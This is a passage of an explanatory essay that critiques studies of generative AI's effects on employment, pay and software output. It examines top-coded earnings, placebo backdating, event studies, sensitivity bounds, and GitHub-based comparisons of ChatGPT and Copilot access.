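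Medians avoid most of this problem. In a reply on its user forum, *Are increasing wages measured by EARNWEEK2 the result of top-code changes?*, IPUMS explains that a new cap should not affect the median and recommends running an analysis with and without the capped respondents. But because people tend to report round numbers, median pay in a small occupation can stay the same for months and then jump. The median also equals the cap in any occupation where more than half the workers earn above it.

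The new rule was phased in, which allows a more direct test. From April 2023 to March 2024, households in their fourth interview had the new cap and those in their eighth had the old one. A researcher could estimate the pay gap between exposed and other occupations separately for the two groups. ChatGPT should have affected both about equally, so a much wider gap in the fourth-interview group would come from the cap. An event study could also help, because the cap should produce one step in April 2023 and another in April 2024, while the spread of AI should produce a gradual rise.

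Chen and colleagues vary the exposure score in their robustness checks, but they don't use medians or a common cap in any of them. Their pay estimates are mostly positive for both automation and augmentation. If AI raised pay by helping people do their jobs, we would expect a larger gain from augmentation than from automation. A change in how the survey records top earners would produce positive estimates for both, but so would a large overlap between the automation and augmentation scores.

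The new cap also makes average earnings noisier in the later months than in the months used to choose the weights, especially in well-paid occupations. In an occupation with 20 earnings reports in a month, one person recorded at $9,335 instead of $2,885 raises the average by $322.

A change in who works in exposed occupations matters less. Suppose workers under 25 make up 8 percent of an occupation and earn $900 a week, while everyone else earns $1,500. If a fifth of the young workers leave, average pay rises by $9 without anyone getting a raise. Measuring pay in dollars instead of logs adds a moderate bias. If real pay grew by 5 percent everywhere and exposed occupations started $400 a week ahead, the gap would widen by $20.

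The cap applies only to earnings, so it does not affect Chen and colleagues' unemployment result. Their pay result needs at least one of these checks before anyone treats it as an effect of AI.

### The Finnish register

The Finnish Incomes Register, which the tax authority maintains, has no such cap. In their 2024 working paper, Kauhanen and Rouvinen also compared occupations above and below median exposure within two broad groups, professionals and technicians, because the most and least exposed tenths do very different work. They consider these comparisons more credible. The table gives each estimate with its standard error and the 95 percent interval they imply.

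| Comparison | Occupations | Outcome | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom tenths | 92 | Monthly pay | +€78 | 25 | €30 to €127 |
| Top and bottom tenths | 92 | Employees per occupation | +12 | 52 | −90 to +113 |
| Within professionals | 87 | Monthly pay | +€32 | 19 | −€6 to €70 |
| Within professionals | 87 | Employees per occupation | +29 | 36 | −41 to +99 |
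| Within technicians | 81 | Monthly pay | +€38 | 22 | −€6 to €81 |
| Within technicians | 81 | Employees per occupation | −50 | 36 | −120 to +19 |

The main pay estimate is about 2 percent of the average wage. None of the employment estimates is statistically significant, and those for professionals and technicians have opposite signs.

The pay gains within professionals and within technicians are each less than half as large as the main one. Neither is significant at the 5 percent level, but the two together are somewhat stronger evidence. If their errors are independent, their precision-weighted average is €34, with a standard error of €15.

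If AI raised pay, the estimate should be smaller within groups, because occupations in the same group differ less in exposure. But it would also be smaller if the main comparison reflected something else that separates office work from manual work, such as ordinary pay growth. If everyone's pay rose by 4 percent and the most exposed occupations paid €1,500 a month more than the least exposed, the gap would grow by €60 even if AI had no effect, and SDID might not fully correct for this. Pay differs less among professionals than between professionals and cleaners, so this error would also be smaller within groups.

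Kauhanen and Rouvinen's working paper doesn't show how much SDID changed the Finnish results, because it contains no DiD estimate for comparison and no plot of the treated occupations against the weighted controls. In the American study, by contrast, SDID reduced the DiD estimate by five sixths for unemployment but by only 7 percent for pay. The Finnish weights may be close to equal, because pooling 46 treated occupations over 21 months makes the penalty parameter $\zeta$ about 5.6 times the typical monthly variation among controls. The standard formula would give a multiple of 2.4 for a single occupation followed for 33 months, as in the American study.

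Kauhanen and Rouvinen thought the pay gain could mean that AI was mainly complementing workers instead of replacing them. In their 2024 policy brief, *The Effects of Generative AI Are Not Yet Visible*, they also suggested that AI had raised productivity and therefore demand for labour, but warned that the longer-term result might differ. It would be surprising for complementarity to drive pay in the top tenth of their complementarity-adjusted exposure score, because these are jobs where complementarity should be relatively weak.

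### The Finnish pay gain disappears

*Assessing Early Labour Market Effects of Generative AI*, the article that followed in 2025, no longer finds a statistically significant effect on pay. It still finds no significant change in employment, and comparisons within occupational groups give qualitatively similar results. The researchers now conclude that AI may both complement and replace workers in the short term.

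The article covers two years after ChatGPT's release, only about three months more than the working paper. A fading effect is therefore an unlikely explanation. Suppose the estimate for the first 21 months stayed at €78 and the standard error at €25. To bring the 24-month average below the threshold for significance, the effect in the three new months would have to satisfy

$$\frac{21 \times 78 + 3x}{24} < 1.96 \times 25, \qquad \text{or} \quad x < -€154$$

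Pay in exposed occupations would have had to fall from €78 above the counterfactual to more than €150 below it within a few months, a drop of about 6 percent of the average wage. Alternatively, the estimate could have stayed at €78 if the standard error had risen above €40.

Holiday pay is one possible explanation. The Finnish measure includes all taxable earnings, and Finns usually receive holiday pay in June. If this added €500 more to June earnings in exposed occupations than in the weighted controls, it would add about €48 to the average monthly pay gap over the working paper's 21 later months, two of which are Junes. If the time weights fell entirely on the autumn of 2022, the baseline would contain no June to offset this, and the SDID estimate would include the €48 as an effect of ChatGPT.

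June makes up a twelfth of the months in a window of exactly two years. Adding the new months also changes the time weights. If June received a twelfth of the new weight, the false effect would vanish and the estimate would fall from €78 to €30, which is not significant with a standard error of €25. If the weight stayed on the autumn months, the false effect would fall only from €48 to €42. The unit weights might also have removed part of the problem from the start by giving more weight to controls with large June payments. Revised data or a different specification could explain the change equally well.

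The original standard error may also have been too small, because the bootstrap does not account for noise that related occupations share. With the correlation of 0.1 from the earlier example, the true standard error would be about €62, and the €78 estimate would not have been significant.

Later Finnish data show no lasting pay gain in more exposed occupations. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, used a different design to track private-sector pay up to September 2025 and found no persistent gap between more and less exposed occupations.

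The Finnish results also make the American pay estimate harder to believe. The Finnish study compared the top and bottom tenths, which should show a larger effect than the American study's split at the median, yet it found a gain of about 2 percent at first, compared with perhaps 9 percent in the American study. Wages may respond more slowly in Finland, where collective agreements set much of the growth in pay, but it is equally plausible that the estimates differ because the Finnish study did not use a capped survey measure.

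### How large an effect could they have missed?

The absence of a significant effect means little without knowing what a study could have detected. A common benchmark is the smallest effect that would be significant at the 5 percent level four times out of five:

$$\text{smallest detectable effect} \approx (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{standard error} = 2.8 \times \text{standard error}$$

For Finnish employment, this comes to 145 workers per occupation. Kauhanen and Rouvinen's later data contain 1.29 million private-sector employees in 410 occupations, an average of about 3,150 each, so 145 workers is 4.6 percent. The true percentage is probably somewhat lower, because the 2024 study also included the public sector, and the average may not describe the most and least exposed tenths well. Measured against the same average, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 2.8 percent to a gain of 3.6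 percent. The Finnish study is therefore evidence against large relative job losses by August 2024, but not against losses of 1 or 2 percent.

American unemployment takes another step to interpret. If SDID was about as precise as DiD, with a standard error of 0.2 points, the smallest detectable increase is about 0.56 points, which would take unemployment in exposed occupations from 4.1 to nearly 4.7 percent. But people who lose their jobs do not stay unemployed for the whole period. If AI eliminated 2 percent of jobs at a steady rate over 33 months and each displaced worker needed three months to find another, unemployment would be higher by only

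$$\frac{2\%}{33} \times 3 = 0.18 \text{ points}$$

That is about the size of the effect Chen and colleagues estimated. To raise unemployment by 0.56 percentage points, AI would have had to eliminate about 6 percent of jobs in exposed occupations, or nearly 4 percent if each job search took five months. Unemployment would rise even less if employers cut jobs by not replacing people who leave.

*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) relates such figures to how much people use AI. In one of its calculations, the change in employment in occupation $o$ is

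$$\Delta \log L_o = -q\,D\,u_o$$

Here $u_o$ measures AI use in the occupation, $D$ converts use into a share of working hours, and $q$ is the proportional loss of employment for each unit of that share. For one set of American employment data, $D$ is 0.22. If half the people in an occupation use AI, about 11 percent of its hours involve AI, and if $q$ is 0.5, employment falls by about 5.5 percent. The conversion assumes that people in occupations with high AI use work the same hours as others.

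The formula gives a rough idea of what the Finnish employment result can rule out. If AI use was 40 percentage points higher in the most exposed tenth of occupations than in the least exposed, the difference in AI hours would be 8.8 percentage points, and a relative employment loss of 4.6 percent would require a $q$ of about 0.5. With a 20-point difference in use, the study would probably have missed the loss even if $q$ were 1. The smaller difference is plausible, because only 20 percent of employed Finns had used generative AI at work in 2024.

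Small pay effects would also have been hard to find. In Finland, the smallest detectable change was €70 a month, or 1.8 percent. If AI raised pay by 3 percent for those who used it, and use was 40 percentage points higher in exposed occupations, the average difference would be 1.2 percent, which is too small to detect reliably. With the DiD standard error of $20, the smallest detectable change in the American data is $56 a week, about 6 percent of a $1,000 weekly wage, so the data could not reliably have detected a gain as small as the 2 percent that Kauhanen and Rouvinen first reported.

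## What happens when the start date is moved to before ChatGPT?

Backdating tests an estimate by repeating it with a false, earlier start date. ChatGPT cannot have changed anyone's employment in 2018, so any effect the method finds in that year must have another cause. The test comes from research on synthetic control, where it is also called the in-time placebo. The Urban Institute, in *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool to Understand State Policy* (2017), credits it to Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller.

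### The procedure

The researcher picks a false date and deletes all the data from after the real one, so that the months after the false date don't include any real effect of ChatGPT. She then recomputes the penalty and both sets of weights as if the false date were real. She can't keep the original unit weights, because they were calculated to make the two paths parallel over the same months that the test examines. She then estimates the effect and compares it with zero and with the estimate for the real date. Ideally, she repeats the test with several false dates and makes each false window as long as the real one.

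Suppose the researcher applies the test to the four invented occupations, deleting period 4 and placing the false start between periods 2 and 3. Treated employment averages 31 thousand in the first two periods and is 34 thousand in period 3, a rise of 3 thousand. The controls rise by 0, 1.5 and 4.5 thousand, or 2 thousand on average, so DiD gives a false effect of +1 thousand. SDID puts all the time weight on period 2. With a vanishingly small penalty, the treated occupation and the weighted controls both grow by 2 thousand between periods 2 and 3, so the false effect is zero.

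| Method | False start (true effect 0) | Real start (true effect −1) |
|---|---|---|
| DiD | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| SDID, vanishing penalty | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| SDID, published penalty | +0.38 | −0.56 |

DiD's false effect is as large as its estimate for the real date, which is a good reason to distrust that estimate. SDID with the published penalty also produces a false effect, which correctly indicates that its estimate for the real date is too high.

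Subtracting the false effect from an estimate removes the bias only if the bias is the same in both windows, and even then it adds the noise of the false estimate to that of the real one. For SDID with the published penalty, subtraction gives −0.94, which is nearly right. For DiD it gives zero, which is still wrong, because the common shock grew faster after the real date and DiD's bias doubled from 1 to 2.

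A large estimated effect at the false start date shows that the comparison failed in the earlier window. It doesn't show the size or direction of any error after the real date. An estimate near zero is reassuring, but no test on earlier data can rule out a new shock after ChatGPT's release.

### Young workers in Norway

*Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Facius and Iacono, 2026) backdates an SDID estimate of ChatGPT's effect on employment. It uses Norwegian administrative registers covering the whole population from 2015 to March 2025. Its main question is whether generative AI has displaced early-career workers, defined as those aged 22 to 25. Norway is a good place to look for early effects. In 2025, 35 percent of its workers used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe, compared with an EU average of 15 percent, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing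 Young Job Seekers*.

Facius and Iacono used three designs that miss different effects. The main one was a within-firm DiD, which compares changes in more and less exposed jobs at the same employer. This removes anything that affects the whole firm equally, such as a fall in orders, but it misses jobs that disappear because AI makes the whole firm shrink or close.

They also ran SDID on occupations, with separate estimates for each age band. These estimates can include jobs lost when firms shrink or close, but there are far fewer occupations than firms to compare.

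The third design was a firm-level shift-share, in which a firm's exposure is usually the average score of its occupations, weighted by their shares of its staff before the release. With the Eloundou scores, a firm with 60 percent software developers and 40 percent office cleaners would score about 0.47. The researcher then compares firms with high and low scores.

Facius and Iacono found no robust evidence that young workers in highly exposed occupations had lost jobs. Their estimates for young workers were negative, but small and not statistically significant. They also found no robust response in other age groups or in outcomes for people who already had jobs.

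When Facius and Iacono moved the start date in their SDID analysis to before ChatGPT's release, the estimates were larger in absolute size than those for the real date in most age bands. They conclude that the apparent decline after 2022 at least partly reflects older trends instead of a clean break when generative AI arrived.

This conclusion is reasonable, but it requires the false estimates to be mostly negative as well as large. If exposed occupations had gained 4 percent in the false window and lost 2 percent in the real one, the false estimate would be larger in absolute size, but the decline would appear only in the real window.

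SDID is designed to remove old trends, but one could survive for at least three reasons. Perhaps no weighted average of less exposed occupations followed the same trend as young people's employment in exposed occupations, or the penalty kept the algorithm from using the best match. The trend may also have changed speed after the false date. The real estimate probably has a similar bias in the first two cases, but it might not in the third.

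### The pandemic and the noise

The pandemic complicates any backdating exercise for ChatGPT. Facius and Iacono's monthly data cover 95 months up to the release and 28 after it. A false 28-month window ending in November 2022 would start in August 2020. It would include much of the pandemic and the recovery, and the first 14 months of Norway's interest-rate rises.

If the pandemic caused the false effect, that effect is only weak evidence of bias in the real estimate, because the pandemic's influence had largely faded by 2023. If interest rates caused it, the same bias probably continued after ChatGPT's release, because Norwegian rates kept rising until about the end of 2023.

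Backdating may also exaggerate the bias from the pandemic, because unit weights chosen from data before 2020 cannot balance occupations' responses to it. The weights for the real start date use data from the pandemic, so they can at least partly balance those responses.

A researcher could avoid both shocks with a false window from November 2017 to February 2020, which is also 28 months long. That would leave only 34 months for choosing the unit weights, about a third as many as for the real date, so the match would probably be worse. A researcher could also look much further back. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the recent gap between young and older American workers in exposed industries with the gaps that followed earlier recessions, including the one in 2001.

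Noise makes it harder to interpret a comparison between the estimates from the false and real start dates. The table shows how often the false-date estimate would be larger in absolute value if the two estimates had independent errors and the true effect at the false date were zero.

| True effect of AI | Both equally noisy | False estimate twice as noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 70% |
| One standard error of the real estimate | 36% | 59% |
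| Two standard errors of the real estimate | 14% | 36% |

If the standard error were 2 percent and the pandemic doubled the noise in the false window, a real loss of 2 percent of jobs would be smaller than the false estimate more than half the time. The age bands aren't independent tests, because a shock to an occupation usually affects workers of several ages. The Norwegian backdating result is therefore good evidence against a large, clear break at ChatGPT's release, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

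Iacono told Norwegian SciTech News that it is "simply too early to tell" but that there are hints in the data that young people are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations. The end date matters because Hernæs and Kostøl, whose records run to February 2026, saw a gap open among 22- to 25-year-olds only from spring 2025.

### Event studies can show false breaks

An event study can show whether the gap opened at ChatGPT's release, before it or long after. Ciccia (2024), in *A Short Note on Event-Study Synthetic Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, extends the SDID event study to treatments with several start dates. He calculates an effect for each number of periods since treatment began in an occupation. He then shows that the average of these effects, weighted by the number of treated occupations used to estimate each one, equals the overall SDID estimate.

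The last points on such a plot may come from only a few occupations. In the earlier example, the effect is −6 percent for four programming occupations, observed for 39 months, and −1 percent for 96 others, observed for 34. The plot shows −1.2 percent for the first 34 months and then drops to −6 percent, although no occupation's effect has changed. Ciccia's Stata command, sdid_event, can also report each group separately, which makes this easy to spot.

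A plot can also show a false break when software calculates the points before treatment differently from those after it. Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, simulated 50 treated and 50 untreated units over 26 periods. The treatment had no effect, but outcomes in the treated group rose by 0.5 per period relative to the untreated group throughout. An ordinary event study correctly showed a roughly straight line.

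The default plot from the R package `did` had a kink at the start date. Before treatment, the package compares each period with the one just before it, so every point is about 0.5. After treatment, it compares each period with the last untreated one, so the points rise to 1, 1.5 and so on. The Stata package `did_imputation` produced a sudden drop instead. It measures points before treatment relative to the first period, and points after treatment relative to the average of all untreated periods. Apart from noise, its plot falls from 7.5 just before treatment to 4.25 just after.

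SDID uses the same weighted baseline for every point, so it avoids these errors. But it has a related problem, which Roth describes for methods that predict what would have happened without treatment. The points before treatment show how well the model fits the data used to build it, while the later points show how well it predicts new data. Predictions are usually less accurate than fits, so the gap can widen at the start date even if the treatment had no effect. This kind of over-fitting is a central concern in Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida's (2022) advice on synthetic control, *Synthetic Controls in Action*.

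Some of the earlier points are near zero by construction, because the time-weighted average of the SDID effects before treatment is always zero. If all the time weight falls on September to November 2022, the points for those three months must have a weighted average of zero, whatever happened to the occupations.

Backdating solves the fitting problem by keeping some of the months before ChatGPT out of the fit, so they can test its predictions. A researcher could choose the weights from data up to December 2021 and then plot the gap from January to November 2022. A gap that stays near zero over those 11 months is much better evidence than a flat line over months used to choose the weights.

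### Changing the controls

Researchers can also check whether the result depends on a single control. They remove the control with the most weight, re-estimate all the weights, and see how much the estimate changes. This shows whether the remaining controls could produce a similar estimate on their own. The jackknife doesn't test this because it keeps the original weights.

In the four-occupation example, with a vanishing penalty, dropping either control A or control B leaves the estimate at −1, because the remaining two controls can still match the treated occupation's growth. If C is dropped, the fastest-growing control left is B, which grew half as fast as the treated occupation before the release, and the estimate becomes +1. The negative estimate depends on C, so the researcher should find out whether AI or anything else unusual affected C after the release.

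With hundreds of controls, removing a whole family of related occupations is more informative than removing a single occupation, which rarely changes the estimate much. If nurses, care assistants and hospital porters together have a third of the weight, an increase in health spending could shift the estimate even though none of them has much weight alone.

Another check uses the placebo estimates, which are calculated as if less exposed occupations had been treated at the real start date. If 80 of 1,000 placebo estimates are at least as far from zero as the real one, a result of that size is not very unusual.

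Treating all the construction trades as exposed would be a harder test than using random groups, which are rarely as closely related as the exposed occupations. Interest rates and building activity affect the trades together, so the false estimate would give an idea of how far a closely related group can drift after 2022 with little direct effect from AI. It makes sense to use backdating as well as these false groups, because the groups are tested over the same years and shocks as the real estimate, while backdating keeps the same occupations and changes the years.

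### How much drift would overturn the result?

All of these checks lead to a judgement about whether trends were parallel enough. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace that judgement with a calculation. They split the event-study coefficient for each period into an effect $\tau_t$ and a difference in trends $\delta_t$:

$$\beta_t = \tau_t + \delta_t$$

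Before treatment the effect is zero, so the coefficients reveal $\delta_t$, apart from noise. After treatment, the researcher assumes that $\delta_t$ can't change much faster than it did before:

$$|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \le \bar M \times \max_{s<0} |\delta_{s+1} - \delta_s| \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0$$

Period 0 is the last period before treatment, and $\delta_0$ is zero. Setting $\bar M = 0$ makes trends exactly parallel after the start date, while $\bar M = 1$ lets the gap change in each later period by as much as its largest one-period change before treatment. Rambachan and Roth suggest 1 as a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before treatment as after it.

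Suppose an event study gives these invented differences in employment between exposed and other occupations, in percent, relative to 2022.

| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | +1.0 | 0 | −3.0 | −5.0 |

Under parallel trends, the average effect in 2023 and 2024 is −4 percent. But the gap was already moving, by 0.5 points from 2020 to 2021 and by 1 point from 2021 to 2022. If $\bar M = 1$, it could have drifted by up to 1 point by 2023 and 2 points by 2024 without AI, in either direction. The average drift is then at most 1.5 points, and the effect lies between −5.5 and −2.5 percent. If $\bar M = 2$, the range is −7 to −1 percent. The range first includes zero at the breakdown value, about $\bar M = 2.7$. Other causes could therefore explain the whole decline only if the gap drifted at least 2.7 times as fast after 2022 as in its fastest earlier year.

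This rule treats upward and downward drift as equally possible. If the researcher believes that an existing decline would have continued fairly smoothly, she can limit changes in its slope instead:

$$\big|(\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t) - (\delta_t - \delta_{t-1})\big| \le M$$

In the example, the gap was falling by 1 point a year just before the release. If the slope can change by at most 0.5 points each year, the drift from 2022 to 2023 is between −1.5 and −0.5 points, and the drift from 2023 to 2024 is between −2 and 0. The average effect is then between −3.5 and −1.5 percent, which is closer to zero than the original estimate of −4 percent because part of the decline would have happened anyway.

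These ranges ignore sampling error. Rambachan and Roth's R package, HonestDiD, produces confidence intervals that account for it, including noise in the earlier coefficients. Noisy earlier data therefore widen the interval, but they make a conventional test for earlier trends easier to pass.

The pandemic can make the bounds too wide to be useful. If the gap had moved by 5 points in one earlier year, $\bar M = 1$ would give a range of −11.5 to +3.5 percent in the example. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) proposes using the average earlier violation, or some other summary, instead of the largest. In the original example the average is 0.75 points, which narrows the range for $\bar M = 1$ to between −5.1 and −2.9 percent. But using the average would give false confidence if a shock as large as the worst earlier one could happen again.

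A longer post-treatment period also widens the bounds, because the possible drift accumulates. Over $K$ periods, the average drift can reach $(K+1)/2$ times the limit for one period. When Hernæs and Kostøl applied the bounds to Norwegians aged 21 to 30, their 95 percent interval was −2 to 7 percent under parallel trends and −38 to 74 percent with $\bar M = 1$.

The bounds also assume that AI had no effect before the official start date. This is doubtful for programmers, who could use Copilot before ChatGPT. An early effect would look like a difference in trends and could produce a false effect in a backdating exercise that used 2022. In *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, Fenaroli (2026) derives bounds that allow for both early effects and unequal trends. Assuming some early effect can narrow the bounds.

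Rambachan and Roth's method gives bounds that are too narrow when applied to an ordinary SDID event study, because the unit weights shrink the earlier gaps, including the largest violation, on which the bounds are based. Roth warns of a similar problem in event studies that calculate the earlier and later points differently. A researcher could instead measure the earlier violations in backdated windows, where the weights come only from data before the false date.

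## What does the method show for software developers with and without access to the tools?

Studies that compare occupations use those with less AI use as the control group, because they have no group without AI. Two SDID studies of software developers come closer to having one. One compares countries where ChatGPT was available with countries where it was not. The other compares a programming language that GitHub's Copilot supported with one it did not. In each study, the treated and control groups do the same kind of work, so a slump in the technology industry should affect both groups, though not necessarily equally.

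The studies draw on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Neither measures employment or pay.

### Countries with and without ChatGPT

OpenAI at first offered ChatGPT only in some countries. Quispe and Grijalba used the 120 countries on its original list as the treated group and 27 others, which they do not name, as controls. They left out Hong Kong because its activity was unusually high. Their quarterly data start in January 2020, and they date the treatment from the fourth quarter of 2022, although ChatGPT existed for only the last month of that quarter.

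The end date of the data is less clear. Quispe and Grijalba describe two quarters after the start date, but their main table has 2,352 observations, or 16 quarters for each of 147 countries. The estimates therefore seem to cover five quarters after that date, to the end of 2023.

The table gives the estimates per 100,000 people, with standard errors in brackets. A push is an upload of code, and a repository is a folder that holds a software project.

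| Outcome | Baseline mean | DiD | Synthetic control | SDID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes | 742 | +899 (147) | +595 (437) | +646 (146) |
| Repositories | 1,098 | +1,657 (342) | +465 (621) | +205 (134) |
| Developer accounts | 527 | +579 (109) | +14 (204) | +52 (46) |

The increases in all three outcomes are large and significant with DiD, but only the increase in pushes is significant with SDID. Quispe and Grijalba claim significant increases in all three in their abstract, which is true only of the DiD estimates. In an interview with GitHub (2024), Quispe said the results for repositories and developers were not statistically significant.

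The DiD estimate for developers is hard to believe, because it means ChatGPT more than doubled the number of accounts in just over a year. Accounts and repositories stay in the data after people stop using them, so both totals mostly grow. They probably grew faster in countries that already had many programmers. Quispe told GitHub that parallel trends did not hold. For both outcomes, the SDID estimate is about a tenth the size of the DiD estimate.

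Synthetic control has the largest standard errors because it doesn't remove the very large differences between countries in code produced per person, and each bootstrap draw contains a different mix of countries. Quispe also considered eleven earlier quarters too few for that method.

SDID reduces the estimate for pushes by only 28 percent. The remaining increase could be real, since existing developers could push more code without any new accounts. But it is 87 percent of the baseline. If a third of developers in the treated countries used ChatGPT for coding, those users would have had to more than triple their pushes to produce it.

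The choice of units may explain part of this. As with pay in dollars, if activity grew by the same percentage everywhere, the absolute gap between the more active treated countries and the less active controls would widen. Quispe and Grijalba do not report estimates in logarithms, which would avoid this problem.

The results for individual programming languages support the same conclusion. The SDID estimate for the number of people pushing code in Rust is 1.7 per 100,000, more than four times the baseline of 0.4. Rust was a young language and spreading quickly. It is much more likely that it spread faster in countries with more programmers than that ChatGPT multiplied the number of Rust users by five.

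### Did the control countries really lack access?

Some developers in restricted countries used ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. Quispe told GitHub that researchers had raised this objection at a conference. He replied that the barriers still slowed adoption.

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, found no such slowing among scientists. They trained a classifier to recognise abstracts polished by ChatGPT, then applied it to preprints, which are papers posted before publication. In the first ten weeks, use was not significantly different in countries with and without legal access. By August 2023 it had reached about 22 percent of preprints from China and 11 percent of those from countries with legal access. But scientists who must publish in English have an unusually strong reason to get around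 a ban, so programmers may have behaved differently.

Evidence on code suggests that the restrictions, or something associated with them, did reduce the use of AI. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to find Python functions written by AI. The 2025 version of the paper estimated the AI-written share for December 2024 at 30.1 percent in the United States, 23.2 percent in France, 15.4 percent in Russia and 11.7 percent in China. If AI's effect on output were proportional to these shares, a comparison of France with Russia would recover only about a third of the effect in France.

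Some countries also gained legal access during the study. Quispe and Grijalba write that OpenAI added no countries during their study period, but Bao and colleagues date Ukraine's access to 18 February 2023. Saudi Arabia followed in August, and Egypt, Vietnam and Cameroon in November. If any of these countries were among the 27 controls, they became treated before the end of 2023.

AI use in the control countries normally makes the estimated gain too small, so it cannot explain why this estimate is so large. VPNs could make the estimate too large if GitHub infers location from internet addresses. A programmer in Moscow who connects through Amsterdam would then count toward the treated group instead of the control group.

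### Countries differ in more than access

OpenAI's restrictions covered China, Russia and Iran, which all differ from most treated countries in ways that affect programmers. In September 2022, Russia began drafting men for its war in Ukraine, and many programmers emigrated. GitHub assigns developers to the country where they are most often active, so each one who moved to a country with ChatGPT lowered activity in the control group and raised it in the treated group. China ended its strict pandemic controls in December 2022, almost exactly when ChatGPT appeared. SDID cannot balance shocks that began so close to the release. GitHub's published plot of pushes shows nearly parallel lines before the release, but this doesn't rule out effects from those shocks.

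ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023, which allows a comparison between more similar countries. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used DiD to compare GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria and France, and found that Italians became less likely to release new software. A later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), adds Spain to the controls and covers one week on each side of the ban. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the later version found no overall change in productivity among experienced developers, only minor slowdowns in simple tasks such as debugging.

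Two weeks is too short to show how a tool changes the way people work, and some Italians evaded the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses data on 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks. This period includes the end of the ban, so the paper can also check whether any effect reverses when access returns, as a real one should. Still, nothing in the Italian results suggests that ChatGPT came close to doubling anyone's output in early 2023.

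### Python and R

*The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation*, by Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, which first appeared in 2024, compares Python and R, two languages popular for data analysis, rather than countries. Copilot supported Python when it launched in October 2021 but did not support R. The model behind Copilot could write R, but GitHub left R out for business reasons, including the cost of customer support. R programmers therefore had no mainstream AI assistant until ChatGPT arrived, which is when the study period ends.

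The units are packages, which are collections of reusable code. The researchers matched 1,187 popular Python packages to R packages with similar earlier activity and counted the commits, or saved changes to the code, each quarter. The data cover eight quarters before the launch and five after.

| Method | Extra commits per package per quarter | Standard error | Share of earlier Python average |
|---|---|---|---|
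| DiD, all matched packages | 6.8 | 0.9 | 40% |
| DiD, packages with no missing quarters | 5.5 | 0.9 | 32% |
| SDID, same packages as the row above | 4.9 | 0.9 | 28% |

The estimate falls from 40 percent with DiD to 28 percent with SDID, but more than two thirds of the drop comes from a change in the sample. SDID requires dropping packages with missing quarters, which were about a fifth of the total. On the same packages, the SDID estimate is only 11 percent lower than the DiD estimate.

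This change is small partly because the matching had already removed much of the difference in past activity. The penalty probably also keeps the weights nearly equal, because with around 950 treated packages and five later quarters, $\zeta$ is about eight times the typical quarterly variation.

Agreement between DiD and SDID is weak support for the result because both methods compare the same Python packages with the same R packages. Anything that happened only to Python after October 2021 would distort both estimates. Shocks to a single programming community do occur. For example, the researchers left two quarters in 2015 and 2016 out of another comparison because a new version of Python and Google's release of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, had caused a surge of activity.

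Matching on past activity can also create a false effect. The Python packages came from a list of the most popular, while the R packages came from the language's entire archive. An R package that matches a busy Python package may have had two unusually busy years. Suppose R packages average 5 commits a quarter, the matched ones averaged 17, and a fifth of the excess was temporary. The matched packages' activity would later fall by 2.4 commits a quarter, and both methods would count this as a gain for Python, accounting for half of the SDID estimate.

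The researchers also made a comparison without R, using the same Python packages in 2020–22 and in 2016–18, as if Copilot had also launched in the earlier period. SDID gives an increase of 3.4 commits, or 20 percent, with a standard error of 1.7. This estimate is better evidence than the agreement between DiD and SDID because a slowdown in R cannot affect it, though a boom in Python that began in late 2021 could. The researchers also found increases for Rust, which Copilot supported, relative to Haskell, which it did not.

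The timing is a reason for caution, because Copilot was in a limited technical preview for the first three of the five later quarters. The DiD estimates imply that commits had already risen by 22 to 32 percent in that period. If a tenth of contributors had access, they would have had to at least triple their commits to produce that increase. The researchers call their estimates a likely lower bound because not everyone used Copilot. This is true of the effect on users if Copilot caused the whole increase.

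The paper attributes a further rise after June 2022 to a better model. Copilot also became publicly available that month, so wider access could explain the rise equally well.

Yeverechyahu and colleagues emphasise that Copilot increased maintenance more than new features. SDID estimates 1.9 extra maintenance commits per quarter and 1.1 extra commits for new code. But maintenance commits were about twice as common to begin with, so the increases are similar relative to the averages in the data, at 29 percent for maintenance and 34 percent for new code. When commits are measured in logarithms, maintenance increases more, by 22 percent compared with 14 percent for new code.

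### What later tools have done

Both studies cover early tools. The Copilot of 2021 and 2022 only completed code, and the ChatGPT of early 2023 could not edit a project or run tests on its own. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and recorded which AI tools they used. Commits rose by 40 percent with autocomplete, by a cumulative 140 percent once developers also had interactive coding agents, and by 180 percent with autonomous ones.

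These estimates compare people who adopted a tool with similar people who did not, so unlike the access designs, they can be biased by people's reasons for adopting. For example, a developer may start using an agent because a busy project is about to begin, and the project could raise their output even without the agent. Other estimates are far smaller. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports that Daniotti and colleagues associate AI adoption with 3.6 percent more code contributions per quarter by the end of 2024.

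Software output has grown less than coding activity. MIT Sloan reports that the 180 percent rise in coding activity led to 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. They also found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total app use. The SDID estimates in the Copilot study show a similar but smaller gap, with 28 percent more commits and 13 percent more package releases.

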